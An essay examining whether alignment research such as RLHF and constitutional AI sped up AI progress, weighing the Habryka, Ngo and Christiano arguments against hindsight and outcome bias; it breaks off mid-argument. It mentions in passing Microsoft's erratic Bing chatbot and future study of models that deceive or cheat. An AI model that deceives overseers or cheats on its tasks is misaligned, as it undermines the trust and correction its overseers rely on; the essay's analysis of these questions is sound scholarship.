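# Hindsight bias in judging whether AI safety research sped up AI

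## The techniques, the AI race and three separate judgments

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Much of it is alignment research, which is meant to make AI systems do what people want. Two alignment methods are central to a dispute about whether this research sped up AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Constitutional AI, a later method from the company Anthropic, has an AI do much of the rating, based on written principles.

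OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022. Heavy investment and open rivalry among AI companies followed. Some critics say that safety researchers helped set off that rivalry and should have seen it coming. Others reply that the techniques made little difference, that someone would have developed them soon anyway, or that the work was a reasonable bet given what people knew at the time.

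Everyone who argues today about whether AI safety research sped up AI knows what happened after ChatGPT. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. So the dispute is partly about machine learning and partly about whether anyone can still judge the researchers fairly.

### How RLHF works

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a large body of internet text. This gives it a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably make it answer the question it is asked. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team that first put RLHF into a product, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, OpenAI's GPT-3 might start on gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting how text on a random web page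 would continue. The version trained with human feedback answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to imitate chosen example answers. They then apply RLHF, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the main model against it.

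*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT this way. The company hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the supervised stage and then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. Ranking is easier than writing, since a person can often recognise a good answer without being able to produce one.

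The rankings train the reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The training rests on a formula that turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. A lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probabilities to the choices the contractors made. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who will win.

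In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give the quantity to be maximised for a prompt x and an answer y:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π_RL is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_SFT is the probability under the supervised model it started from. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the supervised model, and β sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the model could start giving answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the scores for such answers are unreliable.

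OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that RLHF used less than 2 per cent of the computing power and data that pretraining had used. It also suggests that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users had struggled to reach by careful wording of their prompts. Making existing ability easier to use is different from creating new ability, so a critic of RLHF has to say which of the two sped AI up.

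### How constitutional AI changes the source of the ratings

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) keeps most of this method but replaces the human ratings of harmfulness with a "constitution", a list of roughly ten principles in ordinary language.

The researchers began with a model that RLHF had already made helpful, and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The model then criticised its own answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, sometimes several times. In one example, the first answer recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the revision warns that doing so invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Supervised fine-tuning on the revised answers produced a new model. In the second stage, that model wrote pairs of answers, and an AI chose the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained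 a reward model on the AI's choices instead of contractors' choices, then ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

The method still uses human ratings of helpfulness, so it replaces part of RLHF and depends on the rest. Bai and colleagues wanted AI supervision that could scale as models improved, and they wanted to use fewer human labels, since RLHF typically needs tens of thousands. They also wanted to fix a fault in their earlier assistant, which often evaded awkward questions. An assistant that explains why it refuses is arguably safer than one that evades, and it is also a better product. This double effect recurs throughout the history of these techniques.

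### From the 2017 paper to the rivalry of 2023

In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues published work on systems that played Atari games and moved simulated robots, not on chatbots. Contractors compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers cited a long list of earlier papers on the basic idea and described their own contribution as making it work at the scale of modern neural networks. They also tied the work to worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values, which is why people count it as safety research.

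*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* then applied the method to language models in September 2019. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used it to summarise Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times as large, with supervised fine-tuning alone, the figure was 43 per cent. The team again gave long-term concern about misaligned AI as part of their motive.

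On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the service through which outside developers use its models. Early versions had been available there for about a year. The company called this the first application of its alignment research to its product. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and that they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time when the two models were the same size. However, the models on the API learned from the same human feedback by a slightly different training method from the one in the paper.

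OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and made it free to use. The launch announcement (OpenAI, 2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT. Trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them before applying RLHF. The underlying model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT, OpenAI had changed the base model, the training, the format and the ease of access, so anyone who credits or blames RLHF has to separate its effect from those of the other changes.

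The constitutional AI paper appeared in December 2022, after ChatGPT launched, so it can't have contributed to that launch. Any argument that constitutional AI sped up AI has to be about what came later, chiefly Anthropic's competing assistant, Claude.

Estimates in 2023 put OpenAI's value at 29 billion dollars. In mid-2023, Casper and colleagues named RLHF as a key component of OpenAI's GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. It has stayed in use. Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls it a default ingredient in many training pipelines and notes that RLHF for helpfulness also makes a freshly pretrained model more usable.

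Paul Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 and 2020 papers and then, at Anthropic, the constitutional AI paper. This overlap helps explain why the argument so often turns personal.

### What people mean by "the race"

People who talk about an AI "race" often mean competition over products. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, used the word this way in a comment under Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), where he blamed ChatGPT for "sparking an arms-race between Google and Microsoft". He also pointed to money, since a higher valuation gives OpenAI more to spend on its next model. In the same exchange, Christiano judged research by how many days closer it brought powerful AI. "Acceleration" is used in Christiano's sense here, to mean bringing a given level of AI capability forward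 in time.

Competition between AI companies can intensify without speeding up capability progress. Two companies may rush chatbots to market and spend heavily on advertising and servers while frontier capabilities advance at much the same pace as before. A laboratory may also make a large advance in private, with no visible competition. Showing that RLHF set off a competition for customers would be a real finding, but showing that powerful AI will arrive even a month sooner requires separate evidence.

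### Cause, foreseeability and blame

The accusation "Safety research caused the race, and its authors should have known" combines separate claims about cause, foreseeability and blame.

The causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened if the research had been done later or not at all. The foreseeability claim is that a careful person with the information available at the time would have expected the result, or at least seen it as a real risk. Blaming the researchers means saying that they acted wrongly, given what they could foresee, what good they hoped to do and what else they could have done.

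Suppose a woman lends her neighbour a ladder, and he falls off it and breaks a leg. Without the loan he would have stayed on the ground, so the loan was a cause of the fall. Now suppose the ladder gave way because of a flaw in the metal that no ordinary inspection would have found. She helped to cause the accident but could not have foreseen it. Suppose instead that the ladder was sound and he simply lost his balance. Everybody knows that people fall off ladders, so the risk was foreseeable. But few people would blame her if a storm was on its way, his gutter was blocked, and she had warned him to be careful and held the ladder steady.

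Even the causal claim may be wrong. If the man next door also had a ladder and would have lent it within the hour, the accident was perhaps overdetermined, meaning that it had enough separate causes to happen even without her. Defenders of RLHF argue similarly when they say that other laboratories would soon have done the same work.

Whether an outcome was foreseeable also depends on how precisely one describes it. The woman could foresee that someone might fall, but she could hardly foresee that this neighbour would fall that afternoon and lose his job as a result. Similarly, a researcher in 2019 might have expected human feedback to make language models more useful without expecting a free chatbot to set off competition among the largest technology companies. It is much easier to prove that researchers should have foreseen the first outcome than the second.

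These claims also need different evidence. Cause has to be judged ex post, with the outcome known, because finding out what a piece of research did requires looking at what came after it. Foreseeability, and the part of blame that depends on it, must be judged ex ante, from what was known before the outcome. The psychology of hindsight gives good reason to expect that people will mistakenly use evidence about cause to judge foreseeability and blame.

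### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines the bias as the belief, after an event is known, that it was more predictable than it really was. The paper divides the bias into three parts, which the ladder example can illustrate. The first is memory distortion ("I said it would happen"). A woman across the street who had remarked that the ladder looked heavy now remembers calling it dangerous. The second is an impression of inevitability ("It had to happen"), a belief about the world, which would lead her to say that somebody was bound to fall. The third is an impression of foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"), a belief about her own ability to predict the fall.

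Psychologists differ slightly on how the three components of hindsight bias are related. Roese and Vohs arrange them in levels, with foreseeability at the top and memory at the bottom, though they concede that the evidence for this arrangement is sparse. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, follow the view that the three are independent and can occur singly or together. For the dispute over RLHF, it matters only that a person can show one without the others.

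Hindsight bias can affect both critics and defenders, so both need documents with dates on them to support their claims. A critic may remember a vague unease from 2019 as a clear warning. A defender who says that ChatGPT would have come anyway may well be right, but past events tend to look inevitable, so this is also an easy thing to believe in hindsight.

Hindsight bias turns into blame when people move from "I can see it" to "they should have seen it". Roese and Vohs illustrate this with a malpractice case. A doctor finds nothing in an X-ray, a later X-ray shows an unmistakable tumour, and a second doctor, who has seen the later X-ray, testifies that the first should have spotted the tumour in the earlier one. Roese and Vohs distinguish this from ordinary learning, since the later X-ray is a good guide to treating the patient now. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher deciding what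 to publish today should use everything learned from the ChatGPT episode, and makes a mistake only by assuming that people in 2017 knew the same things.

Outcome bias, which is separate from hindsight bias, is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the decision-maker's information is held fixed. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) illustrates the difference with a patient who dies in a risky operation. Hindsight bias leads people to exaggerate how foreseeable the death was, while outcome bias leads them to think worse of the decision to operate, or of the surgeon, because the patient died. Correcting someone's estimate of the probability therefore does not correct their judgment of the decision's merit. A neighbour might agree that the chance of a man falling from a ladder was one in a thousand and still call it careless to have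 lent him the ladder because he fell, though she would have called it kind if he had come down safely.

Outcomes can still be evidence about decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, point out that a judge often does not know what the decision-maker knew, so a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision. They also allow that it can make sense to punish people more severely for more severe consequences, which has more to do with responsibility and deterrence than with how well someone reasoned. But the better the record of what a person knew and expected at the time, the less the result can add to it, and the people who developed RLHF wrote down much of their reasoning before ChatGPT existed.

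## The view that safety researchers sped up AI and should have known it

In January 2023, Paul Christiano published a post defending his work on RLHF. He thought RLHF mattered little to the business value of AI at that point, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. In comments on the post, Oliver Habryka blamed ChatGPT for an arms race and said he was very confused by Christiano's claim. As far as he could see, RLHF was about the only thing that separated ChatGPT from GPT-3, and it deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success.

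### A barrier to commercial use

Habryka's argument starts from the trouble companies had with earlier chatbots, mainly that they said controversial things. A company that relies on supervised fine-tuning has to find or write good example answers for every awkward situation. Habryka expected that to be painful and hard to control in detail, and he thought RLHF was far more flexible. He later pointed to Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as an example of what companies would have had without RLHF. On this account, safety researchers could speed up AI just by making existing models fit to sell, even if the models got no smarter, because that would bring in money. It would also bring in competitors, which worried him as much as the lost time. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the existing AI laboratories, and he expected regulation to be much harder once both had committed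 themselves.

Habryka also denied that somebody else would soon have done the same work. He said that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, a gap he put at a year and a half. The gap was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. He excluded Anthropic because much of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good in any case. This did not persuade Habryka, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if Christiano had argued forcefully against it. An RLHF team with no ties to Christiano's circle would have persuaded him.

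DeepMind built an RLHF chatbot called Sparrow in 2022, but Habryka can fairly discount it because Geoffrey Irving, who led the project, had come from OpenAI's safety team. Still, the lack of unconnected teams is weak evidence. Outsiders may have failed to see the value of RLHF, or seen no need to hurry while others were developing it and publishing the results.

Habryka said that he had argued for about two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use, and that this was the main point of disagreement at the time. He said that nobody defended the work by arguing that it would happen anyway, because its defenders also told him that it probably would not happen without them. If he remembers correctly, any defender who now says that RLHF was bound to come has changed position. He recalled Christiano reasoning that if RLHF removed such an important obstacle, more commercially minded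 people would already be working on it. Habryka added that he might be misremembering and that some of the exchanges were online. His caution is warranted because hindsight bias can distort memories of this kind.

Habryka says outright that safety research sped up AI, and he gives estimates in dollars and weeks. He implies that the effect was foreseeable, since he says he foresaw it and told people. He blames Christiano only mildly, saying he felt "a bit" like calling him out.

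### Alignment work at three companies

Richard Ngo made the fullest version of the accusation in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (August 2026). Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, so he is writing about former colleagues and often about himself. The alignment community's stated plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities. In his view, its members instead advanced capabilities faster than alignment at all three leading companies, and did so in the name of alignment.

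At OpenAI, the stated purpose of RLHF was to prepare for scalable oversight, methods that would let people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard to check unaided. Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike had each proposed a version. Ngo objects that the engineering soon diverged from the theory. Christiano's theory relied on the safety of systems that imitate people, yet the papers added RLHF because it performed better than imitation. Ngo sees little difference between those papers and the work of "a prescient capabilities-maximizer", and he thinks the promised next step mostly never happened. Several safety-minded researchers were drawn to Schulman's WebGPT, a web-browsing forerunner of ChatGPT, by the argument that a model able to look things up would be more honest.

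DeepMind had paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models because its senior people expected general intelligence to come from agents that learn in simulated worlds. Irving changed that by starting Gopher, the company's first large language model, with Jack Rae in 2020. He then led the work on Sparrow. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had expected the method to fail, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." His statement is strong evidence for Habryka's view, although Hassabis too already knew the outcome when he made it.

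Some people at DeepMind defended language models as a safer path than reinforcement learning. Ngo replies that anyone frightened of reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer RLHF, and he counts the mismatch as significant evidence that they were insincere. This inference looks shaky, because a person could sincerely accept a short final stage of RLHF, which penalizes the model for straying from its supervised version, and still fear an agent trained entirely by reinforcement learning.

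In its first paper, Anthropic set out to train an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". Ngo points out that the company had no existing assistant with faults to fix. It built a general-purpose assistant to have something to align, and described this as tackling alignment directly. He says alignment research merged with capabilities research because helpfulness is also what customers pay for.

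He thinks "harmless" merged alignment with "ideological control". A later Anthropic paper lists six harms in its introduction, and he calls three of them clearly ideological: reinforcing social biases, generating offensive or toxic text, and generating extremist text. A company might well want to block all three without any political aim.

In Ngo's account, constitutional AI was when Anthropic began using AI to judge AI answers, whereas he had hoped for principled ways for people to check them. He complains that this made the word "alignment" meaningless, which is different from claiming that constitutional AI brought powerful AI closer.

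### How outsiders tell the story

Two journalists have told much of the same history, but they emphasize the growth of language models more than RLHF. Karen Hao began covering OpenAI in 2019, according to her publisher. In her book *Empire of AI*, she writes that after the 2017 backflip experiment, Dario Amodei wanted to work with something better than a toy environment. Amodei told her in 2019 that they needed a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". GPT-1 was too limited, so safety researchers joined its creator, Alec Radford, in training larger models.

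A polemical forum post, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, quotes Hao at length on what followed. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale. Some colleagues asked for a more gradual approach. On his website, Amodei says he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and co-invented RLHF.

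Hao's account suggests a second way safety research could have sped up AI. Apart from any effect RLHF had on the finished product, wanting to practise it gave people a reason to build bigger models. Christiano came close to granting this in his replies to Habryka, where he said that the big argument for harm was the role safety-minded people had played in training language models, not RLHF.

Hao calls what OpenAI did "the opposite of inevitable" because other companies and investors put unlimited money into scaling only after ChatGPT. Ngo thinks this goes too far. Computing power keeps getting cheaper (Moore's law), so others could have afforded to build large language models eventually. If he is right, OpenAI only made these models arrive sooner. Hao's claim is about cause. She also criticises OpenAI for habitually justifying its actions as inevitable, which is a step towards blame, but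 she does not say in these passages that anyone should have predicted the race.

Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, and also on Hassabis's rivals and detractors. In a passage that Ngo quotes, Irving arrives at DeepMind knowing that OpenAI already has models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He can't say so, but he urges his new colleagues to up their game. Elsewhere Mallaby writes that the scaling favoured by Amodei, Irving and Christiano "paradoxically" set off a destabilising race. According to Ngo, Mallaby was referring to the scaling up of GPT-2, which Christiano did not support. Ngo's correction rests on Christiano's own word, given years later. Mallaby, too, claims that the scaling caused the race. By calling this paradoxical, he suggests that it ran against what these people intended, which is not the same as saying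 that they should have expected it.

The *Moderate accelerationists* post, which describes itself as "not a balanced analysis", argues that safety researchers sped up AI, should have foreseen it, and are to blame. It holds that Amodei's circle should have seen GPT-1 and refused to go further. It contrasts them with Timnit Gebru, whom Google forced out in a dispute over a paper she had co-written, published in March 2021, on whether language models can be too big. Her case shows that a researcher could object in time, and could lose her job for it, but warning about the risks of large models is different from forecasting a commercial race. The post also concedes that any company first to market would probably have fine-tuned its models for many of the same safety features, because customers and government agencies would have demanded it. This weakens Habryka's argument, which depends on RLHF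 having been hard to replace.

### Why arguments about marginal impact invite rationalization

An argument about marginal impact is about the difference one person's work makes, given what everybody else is doing. It depends on a guess about what would have happened without the work, and nobody can check that guess. Ngo observes that there are always many plausible guesses, so a researcher who wants a job for the money, the prestige or the chance to matter can settle on one in which taking the job helps. He includes himself, saying that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

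Ngo's main example is the thought that someone else would do it anyway. He expects that the ChatGPT team reasoned like this, though he doesn't clearly remember. The most likely competitors were at DeepMind and Anthropic, where people who also cared about alignment were telling themselves the same thing. Each group could treat the race as a given while contributing to it. Ngo compares them to investors who believe that the market is a bubble and plan to sell just before it bursts, but who make the bubble bigger by buying in the meantime. In his preceding post, also called *What just happened?*, he named this pattern "jumping down the slippery slope".

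Ngo also criticizes arguments about overhang, which is unused potential, such as idle hardware, that developers could later take up suddenly. Christiano had argued that avoiding RLHF would leave people underestimating AI for longer, with a more abrupt change when they found out. Ngo says that safety people found such arguments for speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that a shortage of something else would slow progress later. That assumption fails if they speed up every input, because no shortage is left to slow progress.

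One commenter replied that Ngo had misread the argument. According to the commenter, its defenders had always accepted that powerful AI would arrive sooner, but claimed that progress would be slower once AI was close to dangerous, because there would be less hardware to run it on. They thought the extra months at that stage would be worth more than the years lost before. The argument makes sense on this reading, but people can still choose a sound argument because it suits them. Ngo's best example is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told him that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the hardware overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add hardware. Those positions would conflict even if ChatGPT had failed.

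### Whether a charge about motives escapes hindsight

Ngo does not claim to be confident that acceleration has been bad for the world. He says that judgment would take a kind of large-scale reasoning about consequences that he can't do reliably. But he is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, a process he calls pessimization, "can't be trusted with great power". Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied in the comments that for him everything depended on whether the research had made things worse, and he asked for a more careful account of the good it had done. Ngo declined because that account would require counterfactuals that he thinks nobody can evaluate, and because he cared more about how far people had been rationalizing.

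Ngo therefore firmly claims that safety researchers sped up AI. He is also firm in assigning blame, but he blames people more for self-deception and silence than for the damage. He is less firm about whether the damage was foreseeable. He had thought that things went badly in a predictable way, but he softened that view in the comments.

A charge of self-deception is partly protected from outcome bias, because someone who talked himself into a job with arguments he didn't believe did so whether the job turned out well or badly. But "pessimization" describes results, so nobody can apply it to a researcher before seeing what the research led to. To an outsider, a careful person with bad luck looks much like a self-deceiver. Ngo can answer that the pattern appeared at three companies, and that bad luck seldom repeats itself that way. However, Irving took the case for language models from OpenAI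 to DeepMind, and Amodei left OpenAI to lead Anthropic. This overlap supports the causal argument, since it suggests that a few people made a large difference, but it also means that the three companies are not independent evidence of bad reasoning.

It is also easy to infer the wrong motive from a known result, as Ngo did in his essay. He originally contrasted Amodei with Janus, an outsider who had discovered chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to reason step by step) more than a year before it became mainstream. As Ngo understands it, Janus did not publicise it widely for fear of speeding up AI. Ngo wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even the paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data, computing power and parameters. Commenters replied that OpenAI had withheld that paper for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source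 that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo retracted the claim and said he had inferred Amodei's attitude from his position as team leader and senior author.

He may be doing the same with his own past. Ngo reread an old post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI, and is horrified at how sycophantic he was. The vote is on record, but he gave this explanation for it in 2026, after his opinion of OpenAI had changed.

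Ngo's case against Christiano has a related weakness. He finds it suspicious that Christiano's 2023 defence of RLHF did not at first mention ChatGPT and left out the striking results of Christiano's own InstructGPT paper. These omissions may show that Christiano was defensive in 2023, but they are weak evidence of how he reasoned in 2017. Ngo also overstates one of those results. He says the large model that lost to a far smaller InstructGPT had received supervised fine-tuning, but OpenAI's headline comparison was with the original GPT-3. That comparison shows that a model given the whole training procedure beat one without it, but not how much of the gain came from RLHF.

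The critics have a stronger argument when they point to what people did at the time. Besides Janus, Ngo cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation that made its research private by default because it might advance capabilities. People there didn't need to know about ChatGPT to see that safety research could speed up AI. It is less clear whether such restraint achieved much. One commenter, who had pressed the research group EleutherAI not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting, now doubts that it made a difference and isn't sure about doing it again.

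## The view that the effect was small and would have come anyway

Paul Christiano made the fullest case that RLHF did little to speed up AI in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT. He defended his own research but not everything OpenAI had done with it, and in the comments he allowed that people could reasonably call the release "a really destructive decision". Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before leaving in 2021, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit foundation that governs the company's safety practices (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026).

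### Why Christiano expected a small effect

Christiano thought RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Companies could instead train models to imitate good examples, which he thought worked nearly as well, or use cruder tricks to fix obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but he also expected more people to have a reason to develop it. He wrote in the comments that his team did the work before it was a big deal commercially, and that "it would have got done later when it mattered".

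On this view, early RLHF research could speed up AI only between the time RLHF became valuable to companies and the time someone else would have had it working. Nobody knows how long that period would have been. Oliver Habryka observes that no unconnected laboratory built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which suggests that the period might have been long. Christiano can answer that the commercial pressure to build one had hardly begun.

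A commenter under Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* argued that a company that can't align its current model can't deploy it, and so struggles to pay for the next one. If so, companies would have worked hard to find RLHF or a substitute, but every month of searching would have cost them money. Such strong demand makes it more likely that RLHF would have come anyway, but less likely that its effect was small.

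Christiano also expected safety researchers' accidental contribution to be a small part of total AI progress, because they are a small fraction of the people working on AI, they aren't trying to speed it up, and adding more people to the field at once brings diminishing returns. He accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn this expectation. RLHF is a good candidate, because several of the people who developed it worked at the company that later released ChatGPT, and a headcount gives them no more weight than other safety researchers.

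Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about causes more broadly. Christiano said he tends to credit fundamentals where Habryka sees chance and contingency. He complained that if one credited OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the invention of the transformer as generously as Habryka credited ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than there was to explain. A commenter replied under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that such a total isn't always a mistake. If two people found a company that neither would have founded alone, the whole company depends on each of them, so their separate contributions add up to two companies.

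The opposite can happen too, and it is a bigger problem for the defence. Suppose that any of five researchers would have done the work if the other four had refused. Then each made little difference individually, but the five together may have made a large one. Christiano could be right that his own effect was small while Habryka is right that safety researchers as a group had a large effect.

### The footnote about days and percentages

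Long after publishing the post, Christiano added a footnote because readers had understood him in very different ways. He made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but outside the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. He thought there was room for debate in either direction.

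Christiano conceded more in the footnote than in the post, writing that "in some sense this is a big acceleration" and that it would be wrong to dismiss it. He is also a poor example for the argument from small numbers, because he may be one of the hundred people who sped up AI the most and clearly wasn't a typical safety researcher.

Christiano still thought the harm was small. Few people in 2018 were doing anything to reduce the risks of AI, so if the world started paying attention to AI a week earlier, it lost a week in which little would have happened anyway. But this argument holds only if the busy period that follows stays as long as it would have been. If powerful AI comes a week sooner and the attention doesn't, the lost week comes from the end of that period, when Christiano expects safety research to be most productive.

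Christiano's estimate of "a few days" includes his part in training early language models, so his figure for RLHF alone would presumably be lower. It leaves out everyone else's work and everything after 2020, including InstructGPT and ChatGPT, so a critic of the whole safety community can accept it and still think the community's total effect was much larger. He separately guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, though he credited most of ChatGPT's impact to its conversational format and easy access.

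Ngo is right that the original post didn't mention ChatGPT, which appears only in the late footnote. The omission is strange in a post about whether RLHF made AI more profitable, published when ChatGPT was the most talked-about AI product. But Habryka raised ChatGPT in the comments, and Christiano answered him at length. Ngo quotes one of those answers. The omission is some evidence that Christiano framed his defence favourably, but it doesn't show that he avoided the question.

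### Whether delay stores up a faster jump

In his overhang argument, Christiano said that holding back RLHF would have improved safety less than it seemed, because people who underestimated AI for longer would have caught up more abruptly. Elsewhere, in a passage that Ngo quotes, he compared such neglected potential to "dry tinder".

He applied the same reasoning to money. He would rather that the first AI capable of transforming society cost 10 billion dollars to train than 1 billion, because companies already spending close to all they can afford can't suddenly spend ten times more. If companies are still spending little when AI becomes dangerous, they can increase their spending that fast, and capabilities may jump just when people most need time to react.

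The argument also depends on when safety research does the most good. Christiano thinks the great majority of useful work will come when researchers have systems close to posing a real risk, because only then can they study serious deception or cheating in an actual model. But he claimed only that these effects "claw back most of the benefits" of avoiding RLHF. By his account, avoiding it would still have had some benefit from delay, which has to be weighed against the loss of whatever good the research did.

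Ngo starts from a simpler model, in which doing something earlier gives people longer to build on it. Christiano had himself argued that AI would gradually take over more of the work of improving AI, and Ngo points out that early gains should then compound. Only a later bottleneck could interrupt this compounding, and Ngo mocks the search for one that safety researchers aren't already trying to relieve, calling it a "bottleneck of the gaps".

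Computer chips are the most plausible shortage, because factories take years to build. Ngo doubts that even a chip shortage would hold progress back for long, given how much money AI has attracted. According to a figure he cites, AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. One commenter disagreed, saying that chip manufacturing was already at capacity and more money wouldn't soon produce more chips.

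Ngo's other objection concerns a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving their own software at a runaway pace without needing more hardware. He doesn't expect one, but he says many safety researchers now take the idea seriously, including Christiano in non-public talks and writing. If they are right, a shortage of chips won't stop such a singularity, and the people who sped up AI to use up spare hardware only brought it closer.

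This persuaded Sam Marks of Anthropic, who otherwise found Christiano's arguments for his past work mostly solid. Marks wrote under *What just happened?* that the overhang arguments "seem bad or half-baked in retrospect". His concession is somewhat more credible because he disagreed with Ngo about much else and had an obvious interest in defending research like his own. But he was judging the arguments by what people believed in 2026, which doesn't show that they were careless when first made.

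Another commenter thought Ngo had drawn the wrong conclusion, because even a software-only singularity would run more slowly on fewer chips, so it would be better for it to start before companies had built so many. That is a fair reply, but it depends on when the singularity would start. Another commenter expected it to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware spending, in which case the attempts to use up the overhang came at about the worst possible time. Someone who had once found the overhang argument "extremely convincing" now doubted that four more years of cheaper chips would have made later progress much faster.

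For RLHF, the overhang argument fits awkwardly with the rest of Christiano's case. If RLHF brought powerful AI closer by only a few days, little hardware could have accumulated in that time, so there was hardly any overhang to prevent. If RLHF made a large difference by helping to start the investment boom, it also helped pay for the chips whose scarcity was supposed to slow progress later. The argument would help most if RLHF had used up spare potential without attracting much new money, but its critics think almost the reverse happened.

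### Counting benefits and harms the same way

In his exchange with Habryka, Christiano said his position "was and is" that somebody would do RLHF sooner or later. Habryka remembered defenders of RLHF work saying that it probably wouldn't happen without them. Both accounts could be right, since a researcher can think something is certain to happen eventually but unlikely to happen soon. Both men were also recalling old conversations after the success of ChatGPT had made RLHF look inevitable.

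If RLHF was bound to appear, so were its benefits. A company developing it for profit in 2024 would also have produced a model that follows instructions and refuses some harmful requests. A defender therefore can't credit safety researchers with those improvements while dismissing the commercial race as inevitable. A commenter on Ngo's essay called this reasoning "a kind of accounting fraud", in which an action's good effects count as counterfactual and its bad ones don't.

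One of Christiano's arguments is vulnerable to this objection. He said it was good to push people towards RLHF because it was cleaner and more flexible than the "hacky" alternatives. But that benefit lasts only if companies would otherwise have stuck with the alternatives, in which case RLHF wasn't bound to come. If they would have switched a year or two later, he can claim credit for only a year or two of cleaner methods.

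His main reply avoids the problem, because it treats benefits and harms alike as matters of timing. He thought it was valuable to do RLHF early "to get started on the next thing", meaning harder safety research that builds on it. Suppose that safety researchers brought RLHF forward by *d* months, and that this brought powerful AI forward by *e* months. The people working on the next thing can begin *d* months sooner, but they also have to finish *e* months sooner. The time they gain is:

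*d* − *e*

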